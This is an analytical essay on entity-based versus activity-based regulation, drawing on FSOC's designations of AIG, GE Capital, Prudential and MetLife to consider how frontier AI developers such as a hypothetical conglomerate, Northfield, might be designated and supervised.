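Economists and lawyers who study financial crises have long debated when to regulate an activity and when to regulate a firm. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev, 2022) classifies rules by what they constrain. An activity rule constrains one activity on its own, as when a regulator limits the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. An entity rule constrains a combination of activities, as when a regulator makes a bank hold capital in proportion to the risk of its loans. A mortgage limit that applies only to banks is still an activity rule, because it doesn't depend on anything else the bank does.

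Under this definition, a law can single out large AI companies and still consist mainly of activity rules. For example, a duty to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons depends only on the model, while a duty to screen employees for possible saboteurs concerns the whole organisation and is therefore closer to an entity rule.

Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, favour activity rules when an activity can both break down even if the firms performing it are sound and be made safe without regulators looking at the firms' other business. They favour entity rules when a firm's failure would bring its activities down with it. Banks need entity rules because the danger comes from combining short-term borrowing with long-term lending, each of which is ordinary on its own.

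The insurance group AIG shows how businesses in different subsidiaries can cause harm in combination. *Regulating Entities and Activities* (Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz, 2019) describes two of AIG's businesses. One sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance against losses on other securities. The buyers could demand more cash as security if AIG's credit rating fell or the securities lost value. The other business lent out securities in return for cash and invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. In 2008 the swap buyers demanded more cash while the securities borrowers asked for their cash back, and AIG needed a government rescue.

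Kress and colleagues argue that even well-designed activity rules don't account for the combined risk of a firm's businesses. In a simplified example, a firm has $10 billion in cash, and in a bad week its swaps could cost it $8 billion and its securities lending $7 billion. If one rule requires enough cash for the swaps and another requires enough for the lending, the firm satisfies both. But it runs out of money if both losses come in the same week, which is likely because customers of both businesses leave when they lose confidence in the firm. Kress and colleagues also think regulators can identify a dangerous firm more easily than they can predict the next dangerous activity.

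They were arguing against official policy. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of US regulators, can place a large nonbank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk*, FSOC had moved towards using that power only where activity rules could not deal with the risk.

Yet Kress and colleagues want activity rules as well, because some dangers come from what many firms do at once. Many of the mortgage lenders that helped cause the 2008 crisis were small, but together they did damage by making the same kind of bad loan. Regulating only the largest firms would have missed them. Similarly, if fifty insurers use the same faulty model to judge claims, a rule for large AI developers would not apply to them, but a rule on claims handling would.

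The IMF (2014) used a grid of four activities and three types of firm to illustrate the choice between regulating firms and regulating activities. Business can move to another type of firm if a rule covers only one type, and firms can move to a different activity if it covers only one activity. Frontier AI law could face both problems. Training could move to a small company if a rule covered only the biggest laboratories, while a rule on training would miss a developer that improved its model mainly by giving it more time to reason.

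Activity rules also need a regulator with authority over everyone who performs the activity, which the United States seldom has. According to Kress and colleagues, nine federal financial regulators and the Treasury share responsibility for cybersecurity at financial firms. State agencies also have their own powers. Under use rules, Northfield would answer to state insurance departments for claims, employment agencies for hiring and transport officials for its vans, but none of them would be responsible for the model that all three businesses used.

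### One model, several sister companies

Suppose Northfield's insurance unit uses the model to handle claims, its logistics unit uses it to dispatch vans, and both run it on Northfield Cloud's machines. A faulty update could stop claims and deliveries on the same morning. The insurance regulator may have checked that the insurer could cope for a week without the model, and transport officials may have checked the same for the logistics unit. As with AIG, each would have looked at one business and missed a risk that the businesses shared, in this case that a single team at Northfield Research would have to fix the model for both units.

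The comparison is limited because AIG's two businesses depended on the same cash, whereas Northfield's depend on the same model. An unrelated insurer that rented the model would suffer the same failure at the same time. Requiring Northfield Research to test its updates would be a development rule, and it would protect that insurer as well as the sister companies. For this risk, the theory from finance supports regulating whoever controls the model, and gives little reason to regulate the retailer that owns it.

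Common ownership creates different risks. An outside customer that discovers a dangerous fault can complain publicly, cancel its contract or sue. The managers of Northfield's insurance unit report to the same parent as the researchers, and the parent may want them to keep quiet about a fault until after the Christmas shopping season. It can also rush an update to suit the shops, or give the researchers customer records from every business it owns. Borio and colleagues raise a similar concern about technology companies that move into finance with data from search engines and online shops. They expect that regulators will need to limit how such groups share data between services.

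Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case closer to AIG's, in which a developer uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. The danger would depend on the model, the trading strategy, the staff and any other systems connected to the model. A laboratory and a trading firm can share a founder, as DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer do. If a fund like High-Flyer traded with an unreleased model, a securities regulator would have authority over the trades and an AI regulator over the model. Each would need information from the other to judge the risk.

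Financial authorities have already considered technology groups that offer payments or loans as a sideline. Borio and colleagues would start with the activity rules that apply to everyone else, but think these will generally be insufficient because one group provides so many services that its failure could do wide damage. *Fintech regulation* (2021), another paper from the Bank for International Settlements, also finds limited scope for "same activity, same regulation" and calls for more entity rules for large technology companies, in areas such as competition and keeping services running.

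Equal treatment is not always fair. Borio and colleagues argue that if the aim is to protect the whole system, even an activity rule should be stricter for a firm that dominates the activity. A model that handles 2% of a country's insurance claims and one that handles 60% perform the same activity, but a fault in the second would do far more harm.

### The 85 percent test

The best-known share test comes from the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Congress wanted FSOC to reach large financial firms that were not banks, without giving the Federal Reserve authority over manufacturers and shops. FSOC's power therefore covers only companies "predominantly engaged in financial activities", according to the text on FindLaw. A company qualifies if financial activities account for at least 85% of either its consolidated revenue or its consolidated assets.

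The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions Relating to Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act (Regulation PP)* (2013) sets out how to do the calculation. A company that reaches 85% in either of its last two financial years qualifies, so one unusual year does not release it. If a legislator copied the test and replaced "financial" with "AI", Northfield's share on the most generous count would be:

($60 million of AI services + $400 million of data-centre rent) ÷ $80 billion = 0.6%

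To reach 85%, Northfield would need $68 billion in AI revenue. The asset test would not capture it either. Northfield's 50,000 chips cost $1.5 billion, which would be 85% of its assets only if the whole group, including its shops and warehouses, owned less than $1.8 billion of property. The weights are the group's most dangerous asset, but they would add almost nothing to the total and could have a book value of zero, because accounting rules generally treat research as an expense in the year it happens.

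| Group | AI revenue counted | Share of group revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield | AI services sold to outsiders | 0.075% |
| Northfield | AI services and data-centre rent | 0.6% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | All of Google Cloud's revenue | About 15% |
| SpaceX, third quarter of 2026 | Its whole AI segment | About 52% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Nearly everything they sell | Nearly 100% |

Only the independent laboratories would earn more than 85% of their revenue from AI. Alphabet's share would probably be far lower, though it depends heavily on the definition. If a regulator counted all of Google Services because Search uses Gemini to write answers, Alphabet's share would rise from 15% to nearly 100%. SpaceX's share would fall to about 26% if the estimated rent from Anthropic did not count as AI revenue.

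The share test therefore has the opposite bias to California's revenue test. Northfield's shops make its laboratory a large developer in California, but they would exempt it under a share test. Neither result depends on the model. A laboratory could even become exempt by growing. If one with $10 billion in AI revenue merged with a delivery company that had $1.8 billion in revenue, AI's share of the total would fall just below 85%, and two years later the merged company would no longer meet the 85% threshold for revenue.

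Lowering the percentage would not solve this. Several commenters on the financial rule thought 85% was too high, but the Federal Reserve replied in *Definitions of "Predominantly Engaged In Financial Activities" and "Significant" Nonbank Financial Company* (2013) that Congress had fixed the figure and left it no discretion. Legislators writing an AI law could choose any figure, but even a 1% threshold would exclude Northfield while covering many ordinary software companies.

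Dodd-Frank borrowed its list of financial activities from banking law, which also sets conditions on how banking groups must carry them out. Some commenters warned that a firm could avoid FSOC designation by ignoring those conditions, since its activities would no longer match the list. The Federal Reserve amended its proposal so that an activity generally counts as financial whether or not the firm follows the safety conditions. An AI law would have the same flaw if it defined frontier development as training a model under a published safety plan, because a developer without a plan would fall outside the definition.

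Other details would produce odd results for laboratories. The Code of Federal Regulations leaves cash out of the asset calculation but counts cash equivalents, such as very short-term government bonds, as financial assets. Suppose a new laboratory raised $3 billion, put it all into such bonds and otherwise owned only $500 million in chips. About 86% of its assets would be financial, so it would count as a predominantly financial company under the existing rule. Under an AI version of the asset test, only about 14% would be AI assets. Dodd-Frank has a second 85% test, for its rules on winding up failing firms, and the FDIC (2013), the agency that insures US bank deposits, notes that this one omits the asset calculation. Under such a test, a laboratory with no sales would have no revenue share to calculate.

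A legislator could instead apply the test to each company in the group. FSOC did this when it designated General Electric's lending arm, although the parent also made jet engines. Northfield Research sells only AI, so it would easily pass an 85% threshold. But Meta Superintelligence Labs and Amazon AGI are internal divisions, so a company-by-company test would count their AI revenue together with the advertising or retail revenue of the company they belong to. Northfield could get the same result by merging Northfield Research into its retail company. If the retail company had $50 billion in revenue, AI services would make up about 0.12% of it. Dodd-Frank has a provision against companies that organise themselves to evade it, but a group that has always kept its laboratory inside a larger company would not have done so to evade the law.

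## Designating firms one by one

Dodd-Frank's 85% test determined only which companies FSOC could consider. A company had no new duties until FSOC voted to designate it for supervision by the Federal Reserve.

A threshold can cover a firm without an official decision. Northfield Research can tell from its own records that its training run passed 10^26 operations, and SB 53's duties then apply even if the Californian government doesn't know about the company. Under designation, the authority has to find the firm, gather evidence about it and explain in writing why the law should cover it. The firm can then ask a court to overturn the decision.

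The main advantage of designation is that the authority can fit its decision to an unusual group. Northfield falls outside several of the automatic definitions because two subsidiaries shared the work on its model. An authority could name Northfield Research and Northfield Cloud together and leave out the shops and delivery vans. It could treat DeepSeek and High-Flyer the same way, or name a start-up whose small, efficient model is below every compute threshold. Designation also makes avoidance harder, because a company can't plan its accounts around an official's judgement as it can around a published number.

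Critics dislike that same freedom. A regulator may treat two similar firms differently, and neither firm can tell in advance whether the law will cover it. Building the case for each designation takes time, and a new government can undo it. FSOC's record since 2012 is relevant to all of these objections.

### Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act

Section 113 of Dodd-Frank gives FSOC the power to designate companies, which are then usually called SIFIs, short for systemically important financial institutions. The National Law Review's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Rescinds Last Nonbank SIFI Designation* lists ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary as chair, the heads of eight federal financial regulators, and an independent member with insurance expertise. A designation needs the votes of at least two-thirds of the members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary's.

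FSOC can designate a company on either of two grounds:

- Material financial distress at the company could threaten US financial stability.
- The nature, size, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could threaten US financial stability, even if the company itself is healthy.

FSOC based all four of its designations on the distress ground. It asked what would happen if the company came close to insolvency during a wider crisis but did not estimate how likely that was, which became an issue in the lawsuit that MetLife later won. The second ground, which concerns what a company does, is the closer model for AI because a frontier developer can be dangerous while it is very profitable. FSOC has never designated a company on that ground.

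The Act lists ten factors that FSOC must consider. Several cover how much the company borrows, how much it must repay soon, and what obligations it keeps off its balance sheet. FSOC also considers the company's ties to other large financial firms and its importance as a lender to households, businesses and governments, and to low-income communities. The remaining factors are the kinds of assets it holds, whether it owns them or manages them for others, the size and mix of its activities, and how closely other regulators already supervise it. FSOC may also consider any other factor related to risk. Congress did not weight the factors or set a threshold for designation, so members who agree on every fact about a company can still vote differently.

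In April 2012 the Financial Stability Oversight Council adopted a rule and guidance that divided its review into three stages:

1. It screened companies by numbers. A company moved on if it had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt.
2. It studied the remaining companies using public information and data that other regulators already held.
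3. It told a company that it was under review and asked the company itself for information, much of it confidential.

FSOC then voted on a proposed designation and sent the company its reasons. The company could ask for a hearing, after which FSOC voted again. A company designated in the final vote had 30 days to sue, and a court could overturn the decision if it was "arbitrary and capricious", the usual American test for an agency's reasoning.

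The first stage was a size test, much like those in the AI bills. FSOC used it only to decide which companies to examine, and crossing the thresholds imposed no duties. An AI authority could use a threshold of 10^26 operations in the same way.

A first group of companies entered the third stage on 18 October 2012. FSOC proposed its first designations on 3 June 2013 and made two of them final on 8 July. The third stage therefore took 263 days for those two companies, neither of which asked for a hearing. Northfield's training run took 94 days, so an AI authority working at that pace would still have been collecting documents when the run ended. Dodd-Frank lets FSOC skip the notice and the hearing in an emergency, but FSOC did not do so for any of the four companies.

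### What designation brought

FSOC chooses the companies, but the Federal Reserve writes the standards they must meet, so each designation began another slow process. The Federal Reserve issued its order for General Electric Capital Corporation in July 2015, two years after FSOC designated the company. The order (Federal Register, 2015) required the company to hold more capital and more assets it could sell quickly. It also covered stress tests, capital planning, a risk committee, reports to the Federal Reserve and restrictions on dealings with the rest of the General Electric group. GE had objected to a proposal that the finance company's board include directors independent of the managers of both companies.

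By then GE Capital was already selling much of its business. In *Draft final order to apply enhanced prudential standards to General Electric Capital*, a memo accompanying the draft order, Federal Reserve governor Tarullo (2015) pointed to GE's definite timetable for the sales and its progress. The Federal Reserve put off some of the requirements until January 2018, which the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, described as a kind of "suspended designation". FSOC released GE Capital from designation in 2016, so those requirements never applied to it.

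The two insurers that FSOC designated in 2013, AIG and Prudential, had even less to comply with. The Federal Reserve proposed special standards for them in 2016 but had not finished the rules when FSOC ended their designations. Federal Reserve examiners did supervise them, and they had to write plans for their own orderly bankruptcy. Much of a designation's effect therefore came from rules that companies expected but never had to follow.

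### GE Capital and its industrial parent

On 8 July 2013 the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated General Electric Capital Corporation (GE Capital) by nine votes to none. The chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission recused herself. GE Capital did not ask for a hearing, according to FSOC's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013), which FSOC published together with its GE Capital resolution.

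GE Capital lent to 243,000 commercial customers, 201,000 small businesses and 57 million consumers in the United States. FSOC worried most about how GE Capital funded itself. GE Capital was the largest US issuer of commercial paper, short-term debt that companies often renew every few weeks, with $43 billion outstanding. Money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, held a lot of this paper. If GE Capital had failed to repay it, savers might have rushed to withdraw from those funds, and banks that borrow in the same markets could have run short of cash. FSOC also feared that GE Capital would have to sell its loans in a hurry, pushing down the value of similar loans at other firms.

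FSOC did not designate the parent company, General Electric, even though it controlled its finance arm completely and guaranteed some of its obligations, probably because of the 85% test. In 2012 GE Capital brought in about 31% of the group's $147 billion in revenue and held about 80% of its $685 billion in assets, so the group failed both the revenue and asset versions of the test, the latter by about five percentage points.

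Designating the subsidiary worked because GE had put nearly all of its lending in one company with its own accounts and creditors. Northfield Research would be about as easy to designate. Meta Superintelligence Labs is a division, so an authority would have to designate Meta Platforms instead.

GE announced on 10 April 2015 that it would dispose of most of GE Capital and keep the parts that helped sell its industrial products, mainly aircraft leasing, energy project finance and finance for GE's industrial customers. When it released GE Capital from designation, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) counted about $272 billion of disposals since 2012. The largest was Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion in assets, which GE spun off to shareholders. GE Capital also disposed of about $99 billion of commercial lending and leasing and $50 billion of commercial property.

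| GE Capital | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion |
| Loans and leases | $277 billion | $72 billion |
| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| All short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Assets it could sell quickly | $57 billion | $77 billion |

GE Capital still had about $482 billion in assets in March 2015, just before the announcement, so roughly three-quarters of the reduction happened in the following year. FSOC voted on 28 June 2016 to release the company from designation, unanimously apart from one recusal, according to the Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

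Another reason FSOC released GE Capital was the support of its parent, GE, which FSOC had never designated and whose finances nobody supervised. GE had guaranteed or taken over nearly all of GE Capital's debt. Instead of credit lines with 54 financial institutions, GE Capital now had one line of about $42 billion with GE, which had its own lines with 44 institutions. FSOC accepted that this reduced the danger unless GE was in trouble at the same time.

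The guarantee mattered sooner than GE expected. In January 2018 GE said it would put about $15 billion over seven years into old insurance businesses that GE Capital still owned. This hurt GE's shareholders but did not disturb the wider financial system. That supports FSOC's judgement that GE Capital no longer threatened financial stability.

GE also reorganised while the designation was in force. In December 2015 General Electric Capital Corporation merged into its parent, and its businesses moved to a new company, GE Capital Global Holdings. A designation that applied only to the corporation named in 2013 would have lapsed. FSOC treated the new company as the successor and kept the designation until it voted to rescind it in 2016. An AI authority would need a similar rule for successors, since xAI's owner and its holding company both changed within five months in 2026.

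### How AIG left

FSOC designated AIG unanimously on the same day as GE Capital, and AIG did not ask for a hearing either. The government had committed up to $182 billion to rescue AIG. At the end of 2012, AIG had $549 billion in assets, almost exactly as much as GE Capital.

FSOC has to review each designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the legal standard. It kept AIG's designation in 2014 and 2015. The next review began in March 2016 but ran into 2017, partly because AIG twice asked for more time. In November 2016 AIG said it wasn't contesting the designation. Eight months later, under a new administration, the company asked FSOC to rescind it.

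AIG's assets had fallen by only 9% since 2012, to $498 billion, but the Financial Stability Oversight Council pointed to a 58% fall in AIG's debt and its sale of an aircraft leasing company and a mortgage insurer that had been leaders in their markets.

FSOC also changed its analysis. In 2013 it assumed that frightened customers might cash in life insurance policies and annuities whatever the penalties, forcing AIG to sell bonds at low prices. In 2017 it gave more weight to those penalties and to how customers had behaved when other insurers failed, and concluded that the sales would be smaller. Martin Gruenberg, who chaired the FDIC, dissented, arguing that FSOC had relied on failures of much smaller insurers in milder conditions and that AIG's liabilities were as easy to withdraw as before.

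Six FSOC members voted to end AIG's designation, three voted against, and one had recused himself. Ending it required two-thirds of the members "then serving", which meant seven votes if the recused member counted and six if he did not. According to the council's minutes (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2017), Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin decided that a recused member was not "then serving" for that vote. A week later, on 29 September, the members adopted his reading by the same six votes to three, and the designation ended.

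Melvin Watt, who ran the agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, thought this was unlawful. He also objected that FSOC had never separately examined AIG under the second ground, the company's activities, and could not properly release AIG until it did. Congress seems to have intended both grounds to count equally. Watt's point would matter for AI because a developer could become financially safer without its model becoming any less dangerous.

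Party loyalty does not fully explain the vote. President Obama had appointed all three dissenters, but he had also appointed Janet Yellen to lead the Federal Reserve, and she voted for release. So did Roy Woodall, the independent insurance member, who had served since the first designations.

### Prudential and MetLife

Prudential contested its proposed designation in writing and at an oral hearing. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated the company on 19 September 2013 by seven votes to two, according to the council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding Prudential Financial, Inc* (2013). One of the two dissenters was Woodall, the only voting member whom the law required to have insurance expertise.

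FSOC conceded that no single bank would lose much if Prudential failed, but argued that small losses across many firms and markets could add up to serious harm. Woodall thought this reasoning would classify every company above a certain size as a threat, although FSOC had promised not to judge by size alone. He also found no precedent for a run by millions of life insurance customers at once. The other dissenter, Edward DeMarco, feared that putting one insurer under different capital rules would distort competition with the rest.

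Prudential had 30 days to sue and decided not to, according to American Banker's *Prudential Drops Attempt to Overturn Systemic Designation*. MetLife, which FSOC designated in December 2014, did sue, and a federal judge overturned its designation in March 2016. After AIG's release in September 2017, Prudential was the only one of the four designated firms still under designation. FSOC voted unanimously to release it in October 2018.

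Prudential's total assets grew from about $709 billion at the end of 2012 to about $832 billion at the end of 2017, yet the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) released it from designation in 2018. FSOC (2018) called it the largest US life insurance organisation and said that its overall capital market exposures did not seem to have changed much. Prudential had less long-term debt and more assets that it could sell quickly, but FSOC relied heavily on a new analysis of how customers would behave, as it had with AIG. Kress argued in *The Last SIFI* that the release was unwise and illegal.

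| Company | Designated | Released by FSOC | Change in total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013, 9–0 | June 2016, unanimous | Down 52% |
| AIG | July 2013, unanimous | September 2017, 6–3 | Down 9% |
| Prudential | September 2013, 7–2 | October 2018, unanimous | Up 17% |

No company is now on the list, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Proposes Changes to Nonbank SIFI Designation Guidance* (2026).

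### Reducing risk or punishing a status

Supporters of designation say it made dangerous companies safer. Mark McWatters, who chaired the credit union regulator and voted to release AIG, wrote that the original designation had achieved its intended effect. Richard Cordray, who led the consumer finance regulator and voted against releasing it, accepted that GE Capital had deliberately made itself smaller and less risky but thought that AIG had not.

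GE Capital is the best evidence for this view, though GE never gave designation as its reason. GE told investors that lenders like GE Capital could no longer finance themselves as they used to, that some businesses would be worth more to other owners, that it was a good time to sell, and that it wanted its finance arm to serve its industrial businesses. But it also announced that it would seek release from designation, and the prospect of stricter capital rules made a large lender less attractive to own. A GlobalCapital opinion article about AIG's release claimed that GE Capital had rebuilt its whole business to escape the label. It seems more likely that designation was one of several reasons for the sales and sped them up.

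A loan still carries risk after it is sold. GE Capital sold some of its businesses to closely regulated banks, and Goldman Sachs's bank took over its online deposits. The Bipartisan Policy Center accepted that GE Capital had become less risky but warned that some of the risk might have moved to less regulated firms. A designated AI developer could similarly sell its model's weights. The developer would then no longer need supervision, but the model would be just as capable after the sale.

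AIG fits the first view badly because it did most of its shrinking before it was designated. Its assets fell by about $500 billion between 2007 and 2012 and by about $50 billion in the next four years. Its securities lending, one of the two businesses that nearly destroyed it, had shrunk from $82 billion to $8.2 billion before FSOC designated the company. AIG was selling businesses to repay the government and because its old business model had collapsed.

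Critics see designation as punishment. When the Financial Stability Oversight Council released AIG from designation, it published statements including one by Keith Noreika, the acting head of the national bank regulator. He wrote that the dissenters would brand the company with a "scarlet letter" because of its history. He also thought that choosing among competitors favoured firms with political connections. Woodall, who was more sympathetic, wrote that AIG's rescue had "unofficially buttressed" the decision to designate it.

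The claim that designation punished firms for past failures has some merit. Berkshire Hathaway, which FSOC never designated, had $666 billion in assets when AIG had about $500 billion (Fox Business, *U.S. Rescinds Federal Oversight of AIG*). But Berkshire also had less debt for its size, and AIG's failure had shown how far its losses could spread. Prudential was designated even though it had needed no comparable rescue, so punishment cannot explain the whole list. Nor does a bad history make a designation wrong. Gelzinis (2017), in *Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake*, accepted that AIG was much smaller and simpler than at the height of the crisis but still opposed ending its designation.

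Both sides claim more than the evidence supports. The threat of heavier rules can push a company to change if it can sell the risky part and prosper without it, as GE could. A life insurer can't easily stop selling life insurance, so its release from designation depended much more on how FSOC's members judged the same business. The frontier model is one business among many for Alphabet or Northfield, so designation might persuade them to give it up. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to rely on, so they would have more reason to sue or wait for a friendlier government.

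### Designation powers for AI

The AI Act lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model as presenting systemic risk even if its developer used fewer than 10^25 operations. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the training data
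- training compute, along with related measures such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text and images
- its results on benchmarks and other tests of capability
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it
- the number of registered end users

This power covers the start-up from an earlier example, which uses 5 × 10^24 operations to distil a small model from Northfield's frontier model. The Commission could rely on the small model's test results without proving that the start-up meant to avoid the threshold. The start-up could challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, or ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. The Commission has had this power only since August 2025, so there has not been time for a history of appeals and releases like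 FSOC's. Any designation should appear on the Commission's public list of systemic-risk models.

The United States is much less open about this. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency determines which systems count as a "covered frontier model", and the benchmarking behind that decision may be classified. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that in August the government and the leading companies agreed a voluntary framework for reviewing such models, which the government did not plan to publish. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either of those terms. It does not appear to cover models whose weights anyone can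 download.

Companies can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before release. Reports suggest that access by the developer's own employees would be limited during the review. An independent laboratory might find this only inconvenient, but Northfield's insurance and logistics units already depend on the model. If the framework applied to them, claims and deliveries could suffer for up to a month. However, Northfield might never have to submit a model it uses only internally, because there would be no release.

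FSOC removed confidential business information from its explanations but published most of its reasoning, so outsiders know that it changed its assumptions about AIG. They could not check a classified determination in the same way. A developer that declines to join a voluntary scheme may have little to sue over, though a rival whose models are unreviewed could still lose customers who prefer models that the government has reviewed. Smaller laboratories told Nolan that they feared this, which resembles Noreika's complaint about well-connected firms.

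Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes an industry body that would write and enforce safety rules under a government supervisor, as FINRA does for brokers in the United States. Any entity "maintaining" a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. Designation would be a supplement, used for new companies plainly structured to evade the rules. Thomas would give the supervisor control of the threshold, because existing members would gain from setting it to suit themselves.

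"Maintaining" covers more than SB 53's "trained". If Northfield bought only Calder's weights and kept the model running, it would have to join even without being designated. Designation would matter for a company that stayed just under 10^26 by artificially dividing its work. It would not cover a start-up that built an equally capable small model for honest commercial reasons, though the Commission could designate it.

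Dodd-Frank's anti-evasion provision is a similar backstop. It can let FSOC supervise the financial activities of a company that fails the 85% test. Either backstop would be hard to use against GE or Northfield, because both have ordinary business reasons for their structures.

Thomas finds multi-agency committees such as FSOC cumbersome, and notes that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. This removal power strengthens the political objection to designation. In 2017, Cordray and Watt could vote against the Treasury Secretary without expecting to be fired for it. A single supervisor would act faster than a ten-member committee, but no one else taking part in the decision could publish a dissent.

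| Power | Who decides | What it names | Reasons and challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 113 of Dodd-Frank | FSOC, by a two-thirds vote | A firm | Public explanation; lawsuit within 30 days |
| Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act | European Commission | A model | Decision open to challenge in court; reassessment after six months |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Director of the National Security Agency | A model | Benchmarking may be classified; companies submit models voluntarily |
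| Thomas's proposal | Probably the government supervisor | A firm | Not specified for designation |

Designating a model suits the EU's duties, many of which concern a particular model's tests and documentation, but it leaves open which company in a group must carry them out. The Commission may also need a new decision when the same developer trains a different model below the threshold. Designating a firm covers everything the firm does, including how it screens staff and protects its research, and still applies when the firm develops its next model.

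If an authority designated Calder as a firm and Calder then sold its weights, the designation would stay with a company that no longer had a model. If it had designated the model instead, the designation would still apply after the sale, but the Commission would have to work out whether Northfield had become the provider. An authority could avoid both problems by naming the model together with every company that controls its weights, and by applying the decision to those companies' successors, as FSOC did when General Electric Capital Corporation ceased to exist.

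## MetLife's court victory and the changes that followed

MetLife was the biggest US life insurer when it challenged its designation by FSOC. In March 2016, Rosemary Collyer, a federal district judge in Washington, overturned the designation because FSOC had not properly justified its conclusion. She did not decide whether MetLife's failure would endanger the financial system. An AI authority could therefore be right that a developer is dangerous and still lose in court.

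FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it had reached the third stage of review. Collyer (2016) recounted in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* that staff then met the company 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages of material. FSOC designated MetLife on 18 December 2014 by nine votes to one. The review had taken 520 days from the notice, about twice as long as GE Capital's.

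FSOC relied only on the distress ground. It reasoned that if MetLife came close to collapse, its lenders could suffer heavy losses, and MetLife might have to sell assets so quickly that prices fell for everyone. It added that existing insurance regulators could not prevent this, and that MetLife would take a long time to wind up because it was so complex.

### Whether MetLife was a financial company

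MetLife first argued that FSOC had no power over it because it failed Dodd-Frank's 85% test, which an insurer would seem certain to pass. The test relies on a list of financial activities from banking law, which describes insuring people "in any State" and insurers' investments made under "relevant State law". MetLife argued that its foreign business therefore did not count as financial. More than 30% of its assets and more than 25% of its revenue were abroad, so on this reading it failed both the asset and revenue versions of the test.

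MetLife had told the Federal Reserve something different in 2000, when it wanted to become a financial holding company, a status that lets a banking group own insurers. It listed a life insurer in Uruguay and an insurance agency in Indonesia among its subsidiaries with financial activities. In 2010 it bought American Life, which earned only 2% of its revenue in the United States, and the Federal Reserve treated all of American Life's activities as financial.

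Collyer ruled that MetLife was eligible for designation. By then MetLife had conceded that American Life's investments complied with Delaware law, and it relied on a distinction between "strategic" and "portfolio" investments. She held that MetLife had raised this too late and that the statute contains no such distinction. She also noted that assets need only be "related to" financial activities, a phrase that courts read broadly.

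A conglomerate that disputed its status as an AI company would have the same trouble with its own filings. SpaceX, for example, tells investors that its AI segment includes computing capacity, so it could not easily argue in court that renting out chips has nothing to do with AI. The statute's wording matters too. Dodd-Frank counts revenue "derived" from financial activities, which is narrower than "related to", and Anthropic's proposal similarly refers to "AI-derived revenue". Northfield Cloud's $400 million in data-centre rent would count more clearly under "related to".

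### Arbitrary and capricious review

Dodd-Frank allows a court to consider only whether a designation was "arbitrary and capricious". Under this standard, judges ask whether the agency examined the relevant facts, considered the relevant factors and gave a reasonable explanation connecting them to its decision, not whether they would have made the same decision. Agencies often win such cases, especially on technical questions.

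Two further rules made the standard harder for FSOC to meet. An agency can change its policy without proving that the new one is better, but it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It can also defend a decision in court only with the reasons it gave at the time. Suppose an AI authority promised to examine a developer's security before any designation, then designated Northfield Research without mentioning security. Its lawyers could not defend the designation in court by showing that Northfield's security was terrible.

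Under Dodd-Frank, a judge can only dismiss the company's lawsuit or order FSOC to rescind the designation. In other areas of US law, courts sometimes leave a flawed decision in force while the agency writes a better explanation. Legislators could give courts that option for AI, since a developer might otherwise go unsupervised for the year or two that a new review takes.

### Vulnerability to distress

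FSOC's own guidance from 2012 caused its first defeat. It had sorted the factors in the statute into six categories. Three of them (size, interconnectedness, and how easily other firms could replace the company's services) were meant to show how much damage the company's distress would do. The other three were meant to show how vulnerable the company was to distress in the first place:

- how much it borrowed
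- whether it might run short of cash because its debts fell due before its assets paid out
- how closely other regulators already supervised it

When FSOC designated MetLife, it used all six categories in its 2012 guidance only to judge the effects of distress at the company, and it assumed that the distress would happen. MetLife objected that FSOC had skipped the half of its promised analysis that assessed the company's vulnerability to distress.

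FSOC replied that it had never promised to estimate how likely distress was, and that the features that make a company vulnerable also help its troubles spread. Collyer noted that FSOC had described companies with heavy debts, little cash and little supervision as "more likely to be more vulnerable" in its guidance, and concluded that it had changed its position. At the hearing, FSOC's lawyer insisted that there had been no change, but suggested as a fallback that FSOC had explained any change. The fallback fails because an agency cannot have given good reasons for a policy change it denies making.

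### Losses without estimates

In its guidance, FSOC had also defined a threat to financial stability as a disruption of the financial system severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy. To show that MetLife posed such a threat, it listed other firms' exposures to the company. For example, it wrote that investors holding $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements, which are deposit-like contracts, "could sustain losses". It did not estimate how large the losses would be or which institutions would suffer them. If it had assumed that investors would recover 70% of their money, it would have estimated a loss of about $9 billion and could have asked whether the likely holders could absorb it.

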